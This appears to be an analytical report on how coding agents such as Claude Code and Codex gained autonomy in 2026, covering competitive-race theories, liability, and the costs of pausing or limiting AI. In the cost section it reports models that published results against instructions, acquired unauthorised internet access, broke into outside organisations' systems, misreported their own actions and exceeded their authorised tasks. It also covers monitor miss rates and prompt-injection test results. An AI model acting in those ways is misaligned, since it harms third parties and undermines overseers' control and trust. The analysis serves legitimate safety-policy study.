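One reading is that Anthropic replaced a weak limit with a better one. Users had already weakened manual approval, and in the one direct test the automated check caught many more dangerous commands than manual approval did. The automated check also isn't subject to fatigue, and it covers many commands that users' own rules had exempted. On this view, the approval limit was meant to stop dangerous actions, and auto mode does that with less reviewing by users.

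The other reading is that Anthropic gave up a human check because people found it inconvenient. In March, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action, and said it was meant mainly for people already skipping the checks. Less than five months later, it made auto mode the default for careful reviewers too. It cited safety, but also longer runs and the 25% gain in pull requests. Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code's auto mode on by default* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts".

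Both readings fit the history so far. Users weakened step-by-step approval because it was inconvenient, and auto mode may still be safer than what remained of it. It is less clear whether a better human check was possible. Anthropic compared auto mode with the existing prompts, not with a system that prompts users rarely and explains each risk well. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a more informative prompt can help people catch much more.

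An experiment could test this by randomly assigning developers, working in their own projects, either to use auto mode alone or to also be asked to approve the few actions that the classifier rated borderline. The researchers would plant harmless prompts that look dangerous. If the group with human approval caught many more of them than auto mode alone, Anthropic had dropped a human check that it could have repaired. If people again added less than a percentage point, the replacement reading would be much stronger.

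Anthropic could also compare the rate of serious incidents per unit of finished work across all sessions, flagged or not. Enterprise customers, who got auto mode six weeks later, could serve as a rough comparison group. If incidents rose at Team customers after August 14 but not at Enterprise customers until after September 28, auto mode would be the likely cause.

If the share of sessions that start in bypass mode has fallen well below 25%, auto mode has brought some users back under a limit. Otherwise, many of the people who rejected the approval prompts have also rejected the automated check.

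## Do rivals and customers push developers to loosen limits?

Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval in Claude Code after many users had weakened it. In the same months, rivals were releasing agents that acted more independently and automated checks were improving, so any of these could have prompted the change. Several theories predict that competition will gradually loosen limits, but the market for coding agents only partly meets their assumptions.

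### Why agents might outcompete tools

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work as a tool. A tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps shows a route. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. If people carried out the actions themselves, they might benefit from the AI's intelligence without the danger.

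The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools would lose to agents both in use and in learning. The argument about use relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share $q$ of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/k}$$

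If a person accounts for a fraction $q$ of the delay in a system's decisions, speeding up the rest can never make the system more than $1/q$ times as fast. In Gwern's example, a trading system can never run more than twice as fast if a person accounts for half the delay in its decisions.

In the earlier example of a 60-action job, approving every action took 20 minutes and the agent's own work took 30. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the job takes 3 minutes without approvals and 23 with them. Supervision then makes the job nearly eight times as long, up from 1.7 times. Approving the actions still takes the person only 20 minutes, so the change matters most to companies that need speed or run many jobs.

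Gwern adds that people may eventually contribute nothing by staying involved. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Chess is a favourable case for the machine, though, because the rules are fixed and a lost game harms nobody.

Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at next. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand random examples, but only about ten if it can pick each one, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned first from records of human games and became superhuman only after playing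 against itself.

But choosing examples during training doesn't require access to anyone's bank account or live website. AlphaGo, for example, played its training games inside a computer. A developer could therefore accept the argument about learning and still restrict what the deployed agent can reach. And much of a language model's ability comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves little agency.

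Developers can also let agents act on their own without removing all limits. Trading algorithms don't need approval for each trade, but their owners can restrict them to a few kinds of action. Amdahl's law is an argument against requiring approval, because the time a person takes to approve actions limits how much an agent can speed up a job. A spending cap or a closed network doesn't add this delay unless the job needs more money or access than it allows.

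Gwern accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". He also cites Eric Drexler's contrary 2019 argument that tools for narrow domains will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Gwern's argument is about which product is better, but a developer might also loosen limits it would prefer to keep because it expects to lose to a rival otherwise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

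A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If no team knows anyone's capability, cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, because the AI works with probability $s$ and the team's own success is worth $e$ more than a rival's. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of $\varepsilon$ if the team wins, which happens with probability $1/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

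$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

More rivals, more enmity and more information about capabilities all make the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety.

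Companies selling coding agents share a market, and several have grown at once, whereas the key assumption in the race argument is that the first team takes the whole prize and that cutting precautions helps it get there. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share the benefit in proportion to their speed, where one that ignores safety may be found out and lose its share. Suppose ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, and precautions have no drawback except lost speed. The unsafe developer gets 60% of the market instead of 50% if customers don't find out, and nothing if they do. Ignoring safety then raises its expected share only if the chance of being found out is below one in six.

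*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about how people behave in such a race. In the experiment, paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe action, worth one step forward, and an unsafe one, worth one and a half. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

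The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe action after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest model.

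The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, the effect that gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safely, they made fewer unsafe choices the further ahead they were, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. For players who had just chosen the unsafe action, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that players imitate rivals than that they fear losing to them. The participants were also individuals in a short game, and companies with customers and lawyers may behave differently.

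### The firms that keep checking

Customers face competition too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI makes better and faster decisions, companies that maintain strict human oversight will probably fall behind those that hand over control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Companies also face pressure to use AI systems because these can work continuously and operate anywhere, and because using them avoids many of the taxes and rules that apply to employing people. Companies that expect to automate a skill have less reason to train staff in it, so fewer people may be able to take the work back.

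Kulveit and colleagues expect the same process in government and culture, ending in a permanent loss of human influence even if no AI seeks power. The narrower claim about oversight in companies could be true even if the larger forecast is wrong.

Some critics object mainly to the larger forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that AI systems would collude against people, and expects decentralised AI with many checks and balances. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, points out that people would still own capital when AI does the work, so they could receive most of the income. The notes also argue that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that the few leading companies and states should be able to coordinate.

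These replies do little to show that companies will keep checking their agents. The rough notes suggest that an owner could compete and stay rich by letting AI make as much money as possible without any oversight.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* disagrees more directly, predicting that people and organisations will keep control and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. The earlier finding that Anthropic's staff spend more of their agent sessions on setting up, directing and monitoring AI is consistent with that prediction, but it comes from one company over less than a year.

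How far a careful company falls behind depends on how much supervision adds to its total costs. Suppose lighter supervision raises pull requests by 25%, the figure Anthropic reports for auto mode. A company could produce the same number with 20% fewer developer hours. If software development makes up a fifth of its costs, it would save about 4% of the total. That matters in a business with thin margins, but many companies survive larger differences in cost. A software company that spends most of its money on developers would feel much more pressure. The saving would be smaller if the extra pull requests led to few extra releases, as in the GitHub study.

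### What changed in coding agents, and when

If competition loosens limits, we would expect developers to make their agents more independent soon after rivals do. The releases in 2026 did come close together. The table combines dates from Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, Michael Truell's *The third era of AI software development* (2026), and Anthropic's announcements. Truell writes for Cursor, which sells the agents he describes.

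| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Code as a command-line tool, and OpenAI's Codex follows shortly afterwards |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Offers its agent to consumers on the web |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Launches the Codex desktop app |
| February 25, 2026 | Cursor | Launches cloud agents that can work for hours on their own virtual machines |
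| March 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Introduces auto mode as an option |
| By July 17, 2026 | OpenAI | Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic | Makes auto mode the default on several plans |

By July, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered an automated reviewer and a way to work without one. Offering a mode is a weaker step than making it the default, because most people may never select it.

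Cursor's cloud agents avoid step-by-step approval by working on a separate machine, as GitHub's autonomous agent does. They return logs, video recordings and a live preview for a person to review. This loosens the approval limit, but the separate machine can serve as a scope limit if the developer keeps valuable systems out of its reach. Truell also wants agents to have "full access to tools and context they need", which would weaken that protection.

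Truell's commercial reason for the change is that cloud agents can run in parallel, which is impractical if a user must approve each step. In March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users, but by February 2026 agent users outnumbered autocomplete users two to one. He says habits changed quickly after the release of models including Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3. Better models could therefore have led all three companies to loosen approval requirements at about the same time, even if none was copying the others.

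The evidence for customer pressure is firmer, because many Claude Code users had already weakened the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. A developer loses little by replacing a limit that its customers are already switching off.

Users can also switch to other agents. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* describes people in early 2026 letting Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, manage their calendars, control their browsers and run scripts. Someone who runs an open-source agent can remove any limit written into its code. That freedom may have contributed to OpenClaw's popularity, but people may also have chosen it because it is free or works with several models.

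Better safeguards also played a part. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across the test sets fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had kept hidden from Anthropic. The check was therefore better when it became the default, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted fewer interruptions.

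Anthropic has also used safety to compete. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in outside material could make an agent do something harmful, such as leak data. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's Auto-review mode. Without an additional check, the rates were 0.09% for Claude and 19.03% for the OpenAI model.

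Most of the gap between the two companies therefore came from the models, but OpenAI's automated reviewer appears to have removed more than two thirds of its model's failures. Anthropic paid for the test, and the attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Even so, the comparison shows that competition can reward a stronger safeguard when buyers can see a score for it.

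Users' behaviour best explains why Anthropic dropped the old prompts, and improved safeguards help explain what replaced them. Pressure from rivals is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. A stronger test would be to track the default permission mode of every major coding agent over time, including GitHub Copilot and Google's agents. If developers tend to loosen their defaults soon after a rival does, even when their own safeguards haven't improved, competition is the likely cause.

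### What token pricing rewards

AI companies that charge by the token earn more when agents run for longer. Before each step, the model reads the history of the job so far, so later steps cost more than earlier ones. If every step adds $t$ tokens to the history, a run of $n$ steps makes the model read

$$t(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 1,000 tokens per step, a run of 60 steps reads 1.83 million tokens and a run of 120 steps reads 7.26 million, nearly four times as many.

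With the cache discount described earlier, a run of 60 steps costs about as much as 237,000 tokens at full price, and a run of 120 steps about as much as 834,000. The longer run still costs about 3.5 times as much, so the seller earns more from it than from two runs of 60 steps. The difference is smaller for agents that summarise their history as they go.

Token revenue alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic introduced auto mode. It first became the default on plans where customers mostly pay a fixed price for use up to a limit, so a longer run uses more of Anthropic's computing power without directly bringing in more money. API customers, who pay by the token, got the new default later. Anthropic may still gain if heavy users move to more expensive plans, or if a more convenient product keeps them from leaving.

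Customers who pay by the token also have a reason to limit the agent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending per developer rose twentyfold. A finance department that sees such a rise may cap spending even if nobody there is worried about safety.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written competitors' behaviour into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires of itself as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

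The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These clauses are direct evidence that developers expect competition to affect their safeguards. But they apply to the development and release of highly capable models, and don't determine whether a coding agent asks before it edits a file.

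If developers promise to keep their limits only while their rivals do, one careless release could lead the rest to loosen theirs. But a company that knows its rivals will respond has less to gain from going first. Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation, based on their experiment, includes a conditional strategy that starts safely and then responds to the opponent's last choice. When selection strongly favored successful strategies, this one did best where unsafe play carried the highest private risk, and always playing unsafely did best where the risk was low.

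### Buyers, liability and law

Anthropic's six-week delay for Enterprise accounts suggests that large customers can slow the move to autonomy. Their administrators can also fix one permission mode for the whole organisation, which makes limits harder for individual users to remove, but they don't always choose the stricter mode. Garner Health used this control to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so it didn't have to maintain lists of permitted commands by hand.

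Liability affects that choice because a company has less reason to pay for review when someone else bears the harm. In the earlier model, review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, $d \cdot h$, exceeds its cost, $c$. If the company pays for only a share $q$ of the harm, it will review only when

$$q \cdot d \cdot h > c$$

Suppose a review costs $1 and catches half of an expected harm of $4, so it is worth doing because it prevents $2 of harm. A company that bears only 40% of the harm saves 80 cents, so it will skip the review. Making the company liable for all the harm would reverse that decision. Insurance could weaken the incentive if careful and careless customers pay the same premium, or preserve it if the insurer charges less to companies that review risky actions.

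Liability may be hard to settle. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which one company develops the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. Each may know too little about what the others have done. A shop whose agent misprices its goods could blame the agent's seller, who could blame the model or the shop's settings.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents aren't automatically classed as high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that selects students for a college could qualify, while one that updates a shop's payment library probably would not.

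The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay gives developers time to make less supervised products normal before the obligations apply. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's oversight rules suit systems designed to work largely without people.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is much narrower. Rules like this can protect employers that want to keep people involved, because rivals within the state can't gain an advantage by cutting people out of these decisions. The rules only work if the person makes a real decision. A manager who approves every dismissal the software recommends may technically comply while providing little oversight.

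### The calls to pace development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

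According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic also committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If both companies follow through, one rival will have copied another's restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety improves at a fixed speed $g$, where 1 is the fastest that either company can develop its AI. If the leading AI gets ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Starting level with each other and with safety, they do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when

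$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective rate of disaster if both race. A company's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ as it develops its own AI at full speed, and shrink at rate $\beta$ as its rival does the same. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and that safety improves at half the maximum speed of development. Pacing is then better for both if the disaster rate from racing is at least 10% a year.

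Even then, the companies may not pace. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low enough, and it stops being stable when the risk is high enough.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In the model behind this result, companies can keep responding to each other, so being able to see a rival's progress helps deter cheating. In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, information makes a race more dangerous because teams choose their safety level only once, and learning that a rival is close encourages them to cut it.

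*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons companies go too fast: competition with rivals, impatience for future profits, and the fact that a company doesn't bear all the risk it creates. Companies could therefore still go too fast to some extent even if competition eased.

Fear of a shared disaster could persuade companies to slow frontier development, but decisions about approval prompts mostly don't carry that risk. If an agent deletes one customer's database, the harm falls on the customer and perhaps the seller, not the rest of the industry. A developer therefore has less reason to hold back unless its own customers leave, a court makes it pay, or an accident leads to rules for everyone. Anthropic's actions in autumn 2026 fit this difference. In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of more capable models, and in October the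 company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

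## What has it cost to withhold autonomy, and what has it cost to grant it?

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld autonomy from their models in 2026 despite pressure to extend it. OpenAI withdrew a long-running model from its own staff, halted tool use by its most capable models, and shelved a model it had planned to sell. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and lost the Pentagon as a customer. During tests that year, agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. Neither company has published a total cost for these events, so any estimate has to rely on partial disclosures.

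### OpenAI's long-running model

The model that published its results on GitHub against instructions was available only to some of OpenAI's staff, so no customers lost access when OpenAI paused it. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it described the episode on July 20, 2026. It did not report how long the pause lasted or what the pause cost.

Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and built the monitor that reviews whole runs. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every miss low in severity.

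The monitor continues to take up staff time, because it can stop a session until the user has looked at it. If the alarm was false, the user lets the work continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. The post doesn't give a rate of false alarms, so readers can't work out how many hours staff lose to them.

The unauthorised GitHub post also gave away a new training method. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A method for a public benchmark is probably worth little commercially, but OpenAI could not have taken back a more valuable result either.

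### The September pause

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that internal use of the models resumed the same day, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at September 20. However, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, dates the decision to halt development to September 25. The halt at its broadest may therefore have lasted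 only six days.

OpenAI used the halt to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and its maintainers have since released a fix that is useful to other companies too.

The pause almost certainly slowed OpenAI's research. Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were writing code faster and running more experiments. During the pause they could still write code by hand, use less capable models or plan later work. If agents normally made them 50% faster, a hypothetical figure, eleven days without agents would put them about 3.7 days behind. Training runs have no such substitute, so they would be delayed by the full length of the pause.

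### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but shelved it on September 28. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes misreported what it had done in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

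Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no new release date. By November 19, the developer site that hosts OpenAI's *Changelog* offered a guide to GPT-6.2 as the latest model, so customers waited at most about seven weeks from the start of October for a newer model.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 builds on the shelved model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, which would avoid wasting much of the money already spent on it.

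Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, released a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI gave up only the extra sales that an improved version would have brought. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement and may have won some of those sales.

The shelved model would also have been worth less to buyers than its abilities suggest. If an agent misreports its actions, its user can't rely on its summary and has to check the work directly, which takes more effort. If it exceeds its authority, each unreviewed action is riskier. Some of the revenue OpenAI gave up would therefore have come from customers who had to supervise the model more closely.

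### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports. Talks broke down early in 2026, and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026).

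On March 3, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This goes further than cancelling a contract, because the department can also order its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when a federal judge in California struck down the designation under a law about sabotage by an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

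On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so it can apply to a supplier with no hostile intent. The majority also disagreed about the motive, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

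The appeals court in effect treated limits on Claude's use as a reliability problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes some of the evidence. At one agency, Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths, and the court found that fear reasonable.

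By June, the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. It later told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

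The $200 million contract is small beside Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $200 million every 26 hours, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic could lose more if military contractors and companies that want to avoid trouble with the government stop doing business with it. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but some may have dropped it as a precaution.

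Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may experience material revenue losses" from the designation and from a presidential order that federal agencies stop using its models. A company selling shares has strong legal reasons to disclose anything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic has lost a large amount. The prospectus also describes export restrictions in June that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models for all customers. That loss shouldn't count towards the cost of refusing the Pentagon unless someone can show that the refusal caused the restrictions.

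Even a complete total would cover more than Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous weapons, because the company had refused mass surveillance as well. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. If the California judge was right about retaliation, part of the cost came from Anthropic's public criticism, and a company that refused the same uses quietly might have lost only the contract.

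### What the agents' breaches cost

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident also affected four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research systems. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. On August 18, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, which was then unreleased, were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

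It also expanded its monitoring, and estimates that this uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed supply of computing power, work that used to take 100 units now takes 120, so output falls by about 17%. Over a year, the lost output equals that of a two-month halt of the same work.

On these assumptions, about 66 days of monitoring would take up as much computing time as an 11-day halt. The real figures could be quite different, because OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads, and it can use idle machines for other work during a halt. But routine safeguards could easily take up more computing time than the pauses that make the news.

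Staff also have to respond to the monitor's alerts. The highest-priority alerts go to people from OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI then reviewed what its agents had done elsewhere, and by October 23 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Rai reports that an experimental model accessed an Australian health system database, but gives no cost and mentions no harm to patients. After checking their own systems, the US Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had accessed no private information, and the US Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases. Organisations have to pay for investigations like these even when no damage is found.

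Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. One incident affected 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach in September. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited recent cyber incidents in its prospectus as an example of the risks of autonomy.

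The breaches have also drawn political attention. Asianet Newsable reports that a US Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. He filed the underlying lawsuit in June, before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach alone doesn't explain the legal fees.

The Hugging Face breach and those Anthropic disclosed happened in tests where the developers meant to contain the agents. They are evidence of the harm that badly enforced scope limits can cause. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when paying customers turn off approval prompts, because customers' agents usually have different tasks and tools.

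### Whose cost is a pause?

OpenAI's September pause could count as a cost of withholding autonomy, since researchers lost the use of their agents, or equally as a cost of granting too much, since OpenAI would not have stopped the work without the incident. Including it in both totals would count it twice.

OpenAI had to do much of the engineering needed to isolate the agents properly anyway, so doing it earlier would have avoided the breach and some of the delay. But a developer can't know in advance which weaknesses an agent will find, and securing every system to the highest standard would slow a lot of harmless research.

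A developer that limits its agents' autonomy suffers most of the losses itself, through slower research or lost sales. But when OpenAI's agents broke into other systems, Hugging Face and other organisations had to respond to activity they hadn't asked for and didn't profit from. If OpenAI doesn't compensate them, it has less reason to pay for containment.

### Revenue over the same months

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second, just after the Pentagon's designation, then rose by 47% in the third. One could cite the first increase as evidence that the refusal cost little, or the slower growth that followed as evidence that it cost a lot.

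Neither argument works, because the cost of a limit is the difference between what the company earned and what it would have earned without the limit. Suppose the dispute reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 5%. Without the dispute, revenue would have been about $17.85 billion, with growth of 54%. The loss of nearly $900 million would be hard to notice because revenue still grew very fast that quarter.

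Other things changed at the same time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth to users' dislike of several Claude models, problems with data retention and a strong rival in GPT-6 Astra, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip. He also observes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. OpenAI did better even though it had suffered the Hugging Face breach and halted research twice in those months, so the timing of such events doesn't show that they caused a change in sales.

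A delay to research would also affect revenue only when the next models arrived, because customers in September were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. A pause could even raise revenue for a while if the company used the spare computing power to serve more customers.

### Which costs are known

The table separates what companies, courts or government bodies have reported from what seems likely and what remains unknown.

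| Case | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Staff lost access; OpenAI built new tests and a monitor | Staff time spent on false alarms | Length of the pause; money spent |
| September pause | Up to 11 days of halted work | Slower research | Money lost; delay to later models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the October release | Some lost or delayed sales | How many customers went elsewhere |
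| Pentagon dispute | A $200 million contract collapsed; the department stopped using Claude | Some contractors dropped Claude | Total revenue lost |
| OpenAI's breaches | Halted research; monitoring overhead of about 20%; more than 100 organisations informed | Other organisations' spending on investigations | Total cost to OpenAI and to others |
| Anthropic's breaches | Halted evaluations and some training | Staff time spent on investigations | Total cost to Anthropic and to others |

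The only sum of money in the table is the value of the Pentagon contract, so these cases can't show whether withholding autonomy or granting it cost more in 2026.

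## What would it cost to limit how models are trained instead?

A training restriction changes the model itself, so the developer loses whatever the unrestricted model would have done better. To measure that loss for outcome-based reinforcement learning, researchers take two copies of a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They apply the reinforcement learning to one copy and then test both on the same problems.

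Comparing successive products doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning in this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a report on Astra's cyber abilities and safeguards, says the model develops exploits far more successfully than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also built Astra on its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

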